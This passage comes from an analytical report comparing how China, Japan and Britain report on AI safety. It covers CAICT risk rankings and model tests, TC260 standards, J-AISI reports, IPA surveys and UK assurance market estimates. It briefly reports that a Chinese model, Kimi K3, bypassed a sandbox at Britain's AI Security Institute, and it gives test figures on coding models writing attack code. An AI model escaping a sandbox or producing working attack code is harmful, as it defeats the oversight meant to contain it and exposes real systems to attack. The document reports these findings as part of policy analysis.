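| Medium to low | Very severe, but unlikely soon and from immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Unproven technology or limited reach | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage |

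Likelihood and maturity overlap, because immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon. Loss of control therefore scores low on both for much the same reason. This scoring may suit a ministry deciding what to regulate this year, but it works badly for a risk that takes longer to prepare for than to arrive. CAICT partly allows for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

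The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Concordia found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed these dangers in public. Their absence from the ranking doesn't mean CAICT considers them minor.

The judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon has also become dated. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the industry ministry, named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

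### CAICT's model tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 through the industry alliance, with more than 30 organisations taking part. The test bank has over a million items and uses more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding malicious instructions in a prompt.

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for its first round of tests in 2026, scheduled for June and July. It would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories included the safety of coding models and AI smartphones, as well as the share of coding that an AI can do on its own, which looks more like a measure of capability than of safety. Elmgren and Guest suggest that companies take part largely because a good score helps them win customers. A company that expects a bad score has less reason to register, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than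 it is.

The most widely quoted result concerns hallucination, which CAICT defines as output that contradicts the facts or the user's input. All fifteen models in one set of tests hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time, though ChinAI notes that the rates varied widely. The January report puts the rate for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, above 30 per cent. These rates depend on how hard the test questions are, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. Comparing them with rates from an American test would also reveal little about which country's models are more reliable.

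In July 2025 CAICT published results for fifteen open-source coding models. It rated one "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, so the ratings represent Alibaba's range better than Chinese coding models in general. In the tests, non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When CAICT asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time.

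CAICT anonymises most of its results, as Ding points out in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. That is three times as much, but a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be much less worrying than one from 20 to 60 per cent. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from following a model from one round to the next or repeating the test.

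The tests have also changed in scope. In 2024 they covered signs of power-seeking or hostility to humans. Ding concluded in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* that the 2025 updates had narrowed mostly to testing for hallucination, then corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. Even with those included, Concordia judged the 2025 results narrower than the original benchmark. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which adds deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and AI agents, but the test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these. The first results covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

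CAICT also tracks companies' safety commitments. It drafted the commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024, and 22 had signed by January 2026. Eighteen companies have disclosed what they did to meet the commitments, and CAICT lists 43 practices from these disclosures, including red-team tests (simulated attacks) and emergency procedures. The companies wrote the disclosures themselves. CAICT suggests that future tests could check whether they are true, which implies that the 43 practices have not yet been verified.

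### How TC260 develops standards

Most national AI safety standards in China come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, to take over work it had previously combined with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Concordia, whose newsletter is a main English-language source on WG9, has since joined the group.

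On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year. They cover agents, guardrails, data protection, grading AI applications by risk, assessing the maturity of organisations' security, and services that imitate human companionship. The list shows where the committee intends to work, but each topic may lead to several standards or none.

TC260 followed this with a 90-page report on agents. It identifies 11 threats and sorts risks by what an agent does, such as perceiving, planning, remembering and acting. Most of the threats are practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

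The eight standards that the report proposes are only planned. At this stage a standard may be little more than a title and a purpose. It becomes a draft once writers start on the text, which the committee can still change or abandon, and only a published standard has a final text. Work on agent safety included documents at all three stages between spring and September 2026:

| Document | Stage | Number |
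|---|---|---|
| Standards proposed in TC260's agent report | Planned | 8 |
| Practice guide for OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China | Draft | 1 |
| Industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data | Draft | 1 |
| National standard on agent security frameworks | Draft | 1 |
| Mandatory national standard on agent safety | Draft | 1 |
| Agent identity standard, GB/Z 185-2026 | Published | 1 |

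Only one of the 13 documents has a final text, so a report could list all 13 but would be wrong to call them "13 Chinese standards on agent safety". The total may also count one project twice, because the first of the eight proposals, for a basic security framework, looks much like the national standard already in the drafting stage.

A survey that counts one text at two stages can record more safety activity even when the newer version covers fewer risks. Elmgren and Guest describe a TC260 technical document on generative AI safety. An early draft mentioned long-term risks such as deception and biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of the standard left those risks out.

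The documents also differ in how binding they are. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a voluntary one and GB/Z a guidance document. The only published item in the table is therefore guidance. The mandatory standard could change companies' behaviour much more, but in September drafting had only started. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

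### Version 3.0 of the governance framework

Many of these standards are meant to put TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework into practice. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions are updates of one document, so a survey of publications should count them once.

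TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use and secondary effects on society. It sets out technical and administrative responses, followed by guidelines for developers, deployers and users. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. This warning is stronger than CAICT's ranking ten months earlier, although TC260 does not give the risk a priority level that could be compared with CAICT's.

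Agents and robots now have their own risk categories, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary. An appendix calls on operators to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when it is retired. These measures are specific enough for an auditor to check, but the framework alone doesn't show that any company has adopted them. TC260 published the matching plan for a national standards system in January 2025 to implement version 1.0 of the framework, and by April 2026 it still hadn't updated the plan for version 2.0.

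### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and saw no sign that it tests models itself. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

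Because the association is a network, the government does not have to choose one institution over its rivals, several of which had tried to become China's safety institute in late 2024. The structure also complicates international comparisons. A table of institutes that listed no model tests for the association would make China look inactive. Including the tests run by three of its members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, would credit the association with tests it neither ordered nor ran, and would count CAICT's tests twice if CAICT had its own row.

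Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. They expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to show whether the association had influence within China. There, the association hosted a session where Yu Xiaohui and representatives of other members launched a new version of the industry safety commitments. The new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). The association had evidently helped to put frontier risk on the industry's agenda, but the commitments remained voluntary.

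### Political control as safety

The sharpest outside criticism concerns what Chinese officials count as safety. China Media Project bases its criticism on standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025, which took effect that November. The standards require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first in their list of 31 main risks, and include anything that undermines national unity. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as an example of undermining national unity.

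China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model named some, but stressed national unity. The test covered only three chatbots and a few questions, but the answers are in line with the standard.

China Media Project concludes from this that Western observers were wrong to see the December 2024 commitments as a sign that China and the West agree on safety. It notes that ten of the 17 original signatories contributed to the standards. But companies must meet the regulator's standards before launching a chatbot in China, so helping to write them isn't evidence of what a company meant by its promises on frontier risk. Some Chinese tests cover dangers that Western institutes worry about. For example, Singer and colleagues mention evaluations of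 whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

CAICT itself wrote in its November report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. This supports the factual part of the criticism, so the disagreement is mostly about whether political compliance should count as safety. If a test combines the two in one score, a chatbot that gives a frank history of Taiwan gets a lower safety score. Separate scores for political content, cyberattacks and loss of control would let foreign readers ignore the first and use the other two.

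Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework defines AI risk even more broadly. OhmyNews found that it includes threats to national ideology and "cognitive warfare", and that it treats supply disruption caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in the technology. A count of Chinese AI safety problems that included every risk on the list would therefore include the effects of American trade policy.

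## The Japanese government institute's annual report

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) also reports on a field it works in, but its report mostly covers the institute itself. Ten ministries and agencies and five government-affiliated organisations founded the institute in February 2024. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan* came out in February 2025 and March 2026, each time with a fact sheet on national policy.

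### The reports and fact sheets

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) has 22 pages, and the first edition has 14. Both editions have the same two parts. In the longer part, J-AISI defines AI safety, lists what it has done, and describes its organisation and difficulties. In the other part, J-AISI sets out its plans.

J-AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) has a main title that means "AI Safety Annual Report 2025", with the English "National status report" underneath, which suggests a broader scope. The download page, J-AISI's *AIセーフティ年次レポート2025*, describes the contents as the institute's own activities in the 2025 fiscal year. Japanese readers can learn the report's scope from that description, but a foreign researcher who collects national reports by title could easily mistake it for a survey of the country.

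J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency are all maintained. This is much broader than Concordia's definition and close to what others call responsible AI. This is why the institute counts a handbook on data quality and a guide to appointing a chief AI officer as safety work. Neither edition discusses loss of control, although J-AISI now plans to evaluate how people could misuse frontier AI.

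In the first edition, the Japan AI Safety Institute listed 11 main events roughly by date, including a summit in Seoul and a trade fair. The second edition groups the institute's activities under evaluation methods, standards and certification, international cooperation, and work with industry. It also reports more finished products, such as an open-source tool for testing AI systems, a catalogue of known attacks on AI, and a cooperation agreement with the American developer Anthropic.

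Japan's 2025 fiscal year began in April 2025, but the second edition includes guides that J-AISI revised that March, just after the first edition came out. This is sensible, since the guides would otherwise appear in neither edition. But a count of publications by year should use each item's date, not the year on the cover.

In the first edition, J-AISI reported 14 international meetings, lectures and training sessions, as well as 60 talks in Japan. The second edition describes the same kinds of events but gives no totals, so readers can't tell whether the institute did more or fewer of them.

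The fact sheets come closer to the national overview that the title suggests. They list and briefly describe strategies, international agreements, laws, guidelines and public bodies. J-AISI's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) had only one entry under AI regulation, an expert panel that was considering whether Japan needed a law. J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) replaces that entry with Japan's AI Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025. The act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, and a guideline issued under the act encourages companies to take voluntary measures.

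Counts from the fact sheets are less useful. The number of guidelines listed under "other government agencies" doubled from six to 12 between the editions. But one of the 12 has since become part of another entry, one is a draft, one had not yet come out, and one is a policy on cloud computing, which leaves eight. The section on laws is similarly broad. It includes the Trademark Act and the rules for flying drones, which matter to some AI products but are weak evidence of how much Japan does for AI safety.

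### The missing national figures

The two editions of the report and the two fact sheets do not give the number of AI safety papers by Japanese researchers, the amount Japan spends on AI safety or the number of AI incidents in the country.

J-AISI mentions a paper of its own on attacks against AI systems and another due in March 2026. On funding, it says only that each country invests "a reasonable amount" and doesn't disclose even its own budget. It has published a framework for responding to incidents and plans to start collecting cases, so a later edition may include incident counts.

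The second fact sheet contains one national figure. Nine of the 25 organisations that had submitted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process by March 2026 were Japanese companies. The process began at the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

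Nine out of 25 is a large share for a country with few of the leading developers. It probably reflects Japan's attachment to the process at least as much as the safety of Japanese AI. The Japanese government launched the process when it chaired the G7, and J-AISI (2026) still traces its own founding to the process in its July 2026 overview slides, so Japanese companies had more reason than most to take part. They also write the answers themselves, like the Chinese companies that disclosed their safety practices.

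### Standards

J-AISI's account of standards is among the most specific parts of its report. Most of the work takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In the year covered by the second edition, J-AISI attended the subcommittee's general meetings in India and Australia. The subcommittee had set up a joint working group on AI in finance and was developing standards for testing AI, including red teaming. It was also developing ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for checking whether a product or organisation meets a set of requirements, known as conformity assessment.

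Members of J-AISI's standards team also served as secretaries for SC 42 and two of its working groups. These seem to be posts in the Japanese committees that prepare the country's votes, because J-AISI lists them under domestic work, next to running the Japanese national committee, and separately reports discussions with the SC 42 secretariat. In English the posts sound as if Japan ran the international subcommittee, so they need checking before being included in a table of international leadership positions.

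In Japan, J-AISI staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS), and each committee met six times. JIS Q 42005 covers impact assessments of AI systems, and JIS Q 42006 covers the bodies that audit and certify how organisations manage AI. The year before, the same people had worked on JIS Q 42001, which covers the management systems themselves. All three are numbered after international standards, so a survey that counted both Japan's JIS documents and the ISO documents Japan helped write would count much of the same content twice. The second edition reports the two new standards only as drafts.

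Another project is "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for an organisation with one for its AI product or service. This would address a real gap, because a company can have a good management system and still sell a poor product. J-AISI discussed the idea with standards bodies and experts in several European countries and formed an expert committee to study it. The committee's stated goal was a "winning scenario for Japan", and the first edition had already described certification as important for staying competitive in world markets. Standards work is therefore partly trade policy, so time spent on it doesn't only reflect concern about safety.

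J-AISI also asked about ISO/IEC 42001 certification in Germany, but neither edition gives the number of certified Japanese organisations. That number would be some evidence of how many use the standard.

### Working groups and partner research

J-AISI set up a Business Demonstration Working Group in March 2025. It has subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment, and more than 30 organisations take part. Each subgroup chooses practical cases and tries out safety evaluations on them.

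A smaller group deals with the open-source testing tool that J-AISI released in September 2025. The tool turns the institute's written guides into test questions and software, because many companies lacked the expertise to do this themselves. The following month, about ten companies joined a task force to say where the tool did and didn't fit their business. J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists harm to users, harm to society and damage to developers' reputations among the risks that such testing should reduce, and companies may find the risk to their reputations more persuasive than the other two.

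In October 2025, J-AISI also started a project to build a shared Japanese safety benchmark for language models. By the end of the fiscal year, its subcommittees were still working on the design and sample data. The status report includes no test scores for any model, Japanese or foreign, whereas CAICT's reports at least include anonymous results.

For research, the best source is a separate list that J-AISI released in September 2025. It covers the institute's five partners: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the National Institute of Informatics (NII), the research institute RIKEN and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). J-AISI (2025) gives each project a number and a title. The following are examples from three of the partners:

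| Partner | Examples of listed projects |
|---|---|
| AIST | Guidelines and standards; evaluation methods for all fields; evaluation methods for specific fields |
| NICT | Checking language models' answers against the web; providing language data for training; "Global Collaboration" |
| NII | A dataset for testing the safety of language models; a large experiment in which people evaluate AI safety |

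The list shows which public bodies are active and what they work on, which is hard to find out from abroad. Counting its entries would mean little, because they range from research projects with an end, such as building a dataset, to activities that any institute could list, such as "Global Collaboration". The list also covers only J-AISI's partners, which leaves out universities and companies. According to the first edition, the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University helped test language models at a safety event in Singapore in 2024, so some relevant work goes on outside the five.

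### The survey of AI users

The second edition also refers to a questionnaire survey, which J-AISI says has tracked the use of AI in Japan since 2024. IPA, one of the five partners, publishes the survey and also houses J-AISI's secretariat.

IPA has run three rounds of the survey. In the first, *AI利用時のセキュリティ脅威・リスク調査*, IPA (2024) surveyed people who used AI at work about security threats and how their employers dealt with them. In the later two, it instead asked whether users receive explanations of how an AI system reached its result, what can go wrong and how to use it properly. IPA reported the second round in *AIの動作・分析・利用方法の説明に関するアンケート調査* (2025) and the third in *AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査* (2026), which came out on 1 June 2026, two months after the status report.

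| | March 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Security threats | Explanations of AI | Explanations of AI |
| AI users surveyed | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| How IPA chose them | From 4,941 people screened | 400 from each of four groups of firms | 500 from each of the same four groups, with equal age bands |
| Aged 20–29 | 7.7% of those screened | 2.6% | 20% |

The four groups are large manufacturers, small and medium-sized manufacturers, and large and smaller firms in other industries. All three rounds used online questionnaires. The 2025 round had 23 questions, 21 of them grids in which respondents rate a list of items, according to slides by Ryuichi Ogawa (2026) of IPA. In many grids in both later rounds, between a quarter and nearly half of respondents chose the neutral middle answer. Some may have had no opinion, but others may have chosen it because long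 grids are tiring to fill in.

In the 2025 round, 97 per cent of these AI users had tried generative AI at work, and 86 per cent had used AI in their jobs for less than three years. Their most common worry was not knowing why an AI system had reached a particular judgement, which 54 per cent considered a fairly or very large concern. Leaks of information came next, at 48 per cent. Between 55 and 58 per cent, depending on the topic, said that people at their workplace asked for or gave explanations of AI.

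In the 2026 round, concern about leaks rose to 54 per cent. Concern about fraud and cyberattacks that use AI rose from about 40 to 46 per cent, and IPA thought it had probably increased again after May. The share who looked up basic information about AI grew from 64 to nearly 80 per cent, but the share who reported explanations at work hardly changed.

It is hard to say how much of this is real change, because the two samples differ in age. IPA acknowledged that the 2025 round had too few people in their twenties, and sensibly repeated the survey less than a year later with equal age groups. It suspects that younger respondents contributed to a ten-point rise in the frequent use of AI to automate tasks. Attitudes to risk also vary with age. In 2026, 61 per cent of people in their twenties considered information about misuse and security threats important, compared with 67 to 68 per cent of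 older groups. Republishing the 2025 results with each age group weighted equally would help to separate real change from the effect of the new sample, although only 41 people in the 2025 sample were in their twenties.

The samples don't represent Japan's workforce either. Half of the respondents worked in manufacturing, far more than its share of Japanese jobs, because IPA wanted to compare groups of equal size. Eligibility also changed. The 2024 screening included civil servants, who made up 6.8 per cent of the total according to IPA's tables, but the 2025 questionnaire excluded them along with students and part-time workers. Perhaps the most useful figure for the country as a whole is that only 16 per cent of the 25,559 people screened in 2025 said they used AI at work, while 68 per cent said they didn't. The 97 per cent who had tried generative AI were therefore selected from a minority.

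Another limit is that IPA told respondents to the 2026 questionnaire to answer from their own experience, not for their organisation as a whole. A figure of 55 per cent therefore refers to employees, not companies, and several of them may have worked for the same large employer. The published results also cover fears of leaks and accidents, but not whether any had happened. The survey is decent evidence of what Japanese AI users know and worry about, but it can't replace the missing count of incidents.

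### How four governments divide the work

J-AISI briefly compares how the United States, Britain, the European Commission and Japan divide AI safety policy from technical work:

| Government | J-AISI's description |
|---|---|
| United States | The State and Commerce Departments work as a team with the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| United Kingdom | An institute inside a ministry brings policy and technical decisions together |
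| European Commission | One organisation is responsible for the law and also promotes the use of AI |
| Japan | The Cabinet Office and ministries set policy and instruct J-AISI, which studies evaluation methods and standards |

By this account, Japan separates technical work from policy most clearly. The British institute can turn a technical finding into a policy decision within one ministry, while J-AISI must pass it to the Cabinet Office and several ministries. A technical body with no responsibility for policy has less reason to adjust its findings to suit a policy, an advantage J-AISI doesn't mention. J-AISI's description is not quite consistent, though, because just before the comparison it claims that, as part of the government, it can promote safety policy directly.

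The comparison is a useful starting point but too short to support many conclusions. J-AISI gives one sentence to each government and cites no sources. It also leaves out legal powers, such as whether an institute can demand access to a model, which may matter more than where the institute sits. The descriptions are almost identical in the two editions, even though the American and British institutes changed their names in 2025 and put more emphasis on security. A reader can't tell whether J-AISI checked the entries again or copied them.

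### J-AISI's difficulties and the lack of an outside check

J-AISI writes about its own problems more openly than most official bodies. It struggles to recruit because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. It calls itself a "virtual organisation" because its members belong to many bodies, each with its own computer systems and rules for handling information. J-AISI finds it difficult to respond quickly because it has several layers of management above it. It also reports pressure to cover more than safety, because the people who use its guides want advice on adopting AI and on copyright and personal data in training sets.

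An outsider would have trouble discovering most of this. For example, a count of papers or standards wouldn't show that incompatible rules on information slow the institute down, a problem that foreign governments planning a similar network could learn from. The admissions are also fairly credible because they are unflattering to J-AISI, although they do support its case for more money and people. The government's AI plan of December 2025 promised to double its staff.

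The disadvantage of self-reporting is clearest where J-AISI describes its successes. It writes that its part in the India AI Impact Summit raised Japan's presence "in a strategic and multifaceted manner", but not how this could be checked. The report's links lead mostly to J-AISI's own website or those of other official bodies. For the testing tool, J-AISI reports that about 100 people attended a public meeting, but not how many companies have used the tool or whether any found a fault with it.

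Small errors are also more likely to go unnoticed without an outside reviewer. The second edition refers to a framework of 12 ministries and agencies but lists 13, perhaps because J-AISI no longer counted the Cabinet Office. The first edition dates the 2024 survey report to May, but that report is dated 4 July. Both errors are minor, but they suggest that nobody checked the details against the original documents, and larger claims may not have been checked any more closely.

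Readers can do one check themselves, by comparing the plans in the first edition with the activities in the second:

| Plan in February 2025 | Result by March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revise the guides to evaluation and red teaming | New versions of both in March 2025 |
| Study ways to automate safety evaluation | Open-source testing tool released in September 2025 |
| Working groups in fields such as industry, healthcare and disaster prevention | Subgroups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment |
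| A new system for sharing information among member bodies | Not mentioned |
| Recruit more people, including from companies | Staff still about 30 |

J-AISI kept its promises where it could produce a document or a piece of software by itself. It made less visible progress on recruitment and information sharing, which depend on ministries and civil service rules, and the second edition repeats the complaints about both almost word for word. J-AISI doesn't compare its earlier promises with the results or explain what became of the information system. A short table in each edition that did so would take little work and would make its account much easier to trust.

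## The United Kingdom's survey of firms that test and audit AI

The British government has studied AI safety work as an industry. Its study includes a questionnaire, like Japan's survey of AI users, but it mainly aimed to count the companies that sell checks on AI systems and estimate how much they add to the economy. British officials call these services AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing, certification and advice on managing risks.

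The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the latest official figures in September 2025, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT wrote that over 524 companies operated in the market, that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. The forecast was new, but the other figures came from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published the previous November.

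The underlying research is older still. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the market's size on DSIT's behalf, and Imperial College London dates the study, by Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz, to May 2024. According to a notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2023), Frontier received a £159,725 contract for work on AI assurance between November 2023 and March 2024, very probably for this study. Its figures probably describe the market at the start of 2024, but the trade association techUK still quoted them in June 2026, in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*.

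### The 524 firms

Frontier's estimate covers four types of firm:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which check AI that they use themselves | 33 |
| **Total** | **524** |

DSIT left out universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations because they don't sell commercial services.

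The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in. If a testing company sells £1 million of audits and spends £300,000 on computing and subcontractors, its GVA is £700,000. So the figure is lower than the firms' revenue, and it isn't the amount customers spent on assurance.

The industry is narrower than the number of firms suggests. DSIT estimated that the firms employed 12,572 people, 96 per cent of them at specialised companies and AI developers. The other 215 firms, 41 per cent of the total, therefore employed about 500 people, or two to three each. The 84 specialists contributed £0.36 billion, an average of £4.3 million each. DSIT describes most of them as very small, small or medium-sized, so a few larger ones probably produce much of the value.

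AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, perhaps because they have the best access to their own models. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. For people with that concern, the number of independent testers matters more than the total. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT acknowledged that independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market. It also credited the 2024 research with finding 161 "UK-based assurance firms", which must be a narrower category than the 524. Using 524 instead of 161 in a comparison with another country would make Britain's total about three times as large.

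### From company data to a list of firms

Official statistics usually sort companies by industry code, but no code exists for AI assurance, so survey compilers have to decide company by company which firms belong to the sector. The British government now also classifies companies individually for a much larger sector in its *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics Volume 1*.

The compiler then needs a list of firms. DSIT's main report gives Frontier's totals and puts the calculations in an annex, but two related studies show the usual steps. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* counts all AI companies each year, starting with figures for 2022. Its researchers first drew up a list of 3,421 possible firms, mostly from glass.ai, whose software reads business websites. According to the study's *methodological annex*, just under a third also appeared in other sources, such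 as the company databases Beauhurst and Crunchbase.

Next, the researchers classified the firms using 217 keywords and categories, chosen with the help of language models and workshops with experts, and finished with 3,170 companies. Using keywords makes the work fast and repeatable, but the results depend on how a company describes itself. A law firm with one web page about AI audits may match, while an engineering firm that tests self-driving cars every day may not if it never uses the expected words.

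Frontier and glass.ai had used a similar method in 2021 to study data assurance, a neighbouring industry that checks the quality and handling of data. Frontier's *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK* describes how they searched over 2 million British businesses' descriptions of their own services. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* reports that 77 per cent of the firms they identified matched only one keyword or phrase, and 7 per cent matched three or more. A single match may well be right for a company with a narrow specialism, but if most of a list depends on single matches, removing one popular keyword could shorten it considerably.

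### Questionnaires and interviews

Once the list is ready, the compiler can send the firms a questionnaire about things their websites don't reveal, such as revenue from a particular service. The AI sector study had answers from 250 businesses in its first edition, 297 in the 2023 edition and 298 in the 2024 edition. The number of firms it counted rose from 3,170 to 3,713 and then 5,862, so the businesses that answered made up about 8 per cent of the sector in the first two editions and 5 per cent in the third. These percentages aren't response rates, because they are shares of all the firms counted, not of the firms invited to answer.

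For the assurance study, the consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries online, a separate group from the 524 suppliers. The main aim was to find out how well companies that develop or use AI understood assurance. DSIT's report doesn't include a response rate. A large sample reduces chance errors, but people who know about AI may have been more willing to respond, and sample size doesn't correct for that.

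Only 44 per cent of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Nearly all (98 per cent) were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35 per cent knew of red teaming. Familiarity with risk assessments may be a poor measure of knowledge about AI, since most managers have come across risk assessments for fire or workplace accidents.

DG Cities also interviewed 30 senior business leaders, which helped explain the questionnaire answers. People in finance preferred the term "risk management" to "assurance", and one interviewee from the self-driving vehicle industry used "performance testing". A company that buys a lot of assurance might therefore answer in a questionnaire that it buys none. Frontier also conducted interviews and concluded, in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, that both supply and demand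 were below their potential. Suppliers have a commercial reason to agree with that conclusion, although it could still be correct.

### Estimating a national total

The final step is to use the firms with usable data to estimate figures for the whole sector. These estimates can easily be wrong when a few large companies earn most of the revenue, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a compiler lists 500 firms and 50 answer the questionnaire. Of the 50 that answer, 46 are small and earn £0.5 million each from assurance. The other four earn £40 million, £20 million, £10 million and £7 million. Together the 50 firms earn £100 million, an average of £2 million. If the compiler assumes that all 500 firms have the same average, the national estimate is 500 × £2 million, or £1 billion.

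If the largest firm, with revenue of £40 million, doesn't answer, the remaining 49 earn £60 million, an average of £1.22 million. The national estimate then falls by £388 million, to about £612 million. It falls by much more than the firm's revenue because each answer represents about ten firms, so when the compiler included the largest firm in the average, they in effect assumed that the country had ten firms of that size.

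A more careful compiler would look for large firms in company accounts before doing the calculation. If the four are the only large ones on the list, their £77 million should count once. The average for small firms then applies to the other 496, which adds £248 million:

| Method | All 50 firms answer | Largest firm left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers × 500 | £1,000 million | £612 million |
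| Large firms counted once, small-firm average for the rest | £325 million | £286 million |

In the second method, a compiler who overlooks the largest firm treats it as a small one, so the estimate drops by 12 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

The better method still assumes that the 450 firms that didn't answer resemble the small firms that did. If half of the 450 earned nothing from assurance and ignored the questionnaire for that reason, the true total would be about £212 million. Telephoning a random 30 of the firms that didn't answer would be more useful than sending out more questionnaires, which the same kind of firm might keep ignoring.

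Large firms dominate real AI statistics. In the 2024 edition of the AI sector study, companies that also had other lines of business accounted for 96 per cent of revenue growth, most of it from a few very large companies. The compiler must also decide how much of such companies' revenue to count. For a consultancy with revenue of £1 billion, raising the share attributed to AI assurance from 1 to 2 per cent adds £10 million, as much as 20 of the small firms in the example.

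### Growth and international comparisons

DSIT compares the 84 specialists with the 17 that the first AI sector study found, and concludes that this part of the market has grown significantly. Some growth is likely, given how quickly companies have adopted AI. But the sector study looked for AI companies of every kind, while the later study looked specifically for assurance firms, so it would probably have found more specialists even if no new ones had opened.

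Britain's older series on cybersecurity companies has a similar problem, even though its aim stays the same each year. The number of firms rose by 20 per cent to 2,603 in the 2026 edition. techUK's *Government publishes annual Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2026* (2026) describes the 438 extra firms as newly established, but also attributes the rise partly to better identification and classification of companies. Employment, which is less sensitive to the addition of tiny firms, rose by only 3 per cent.

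The cybersecurity study also has the closest figure to a newer count of AI assurance firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cybersecurity Market Expands to £14.7bn with Strong Growth in AI* reports that 111 British firms sold security products or services for AI, 68 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure covers only AI security, so it can't update the earlier count of 524 firms, many of which check for other problems such as bias.

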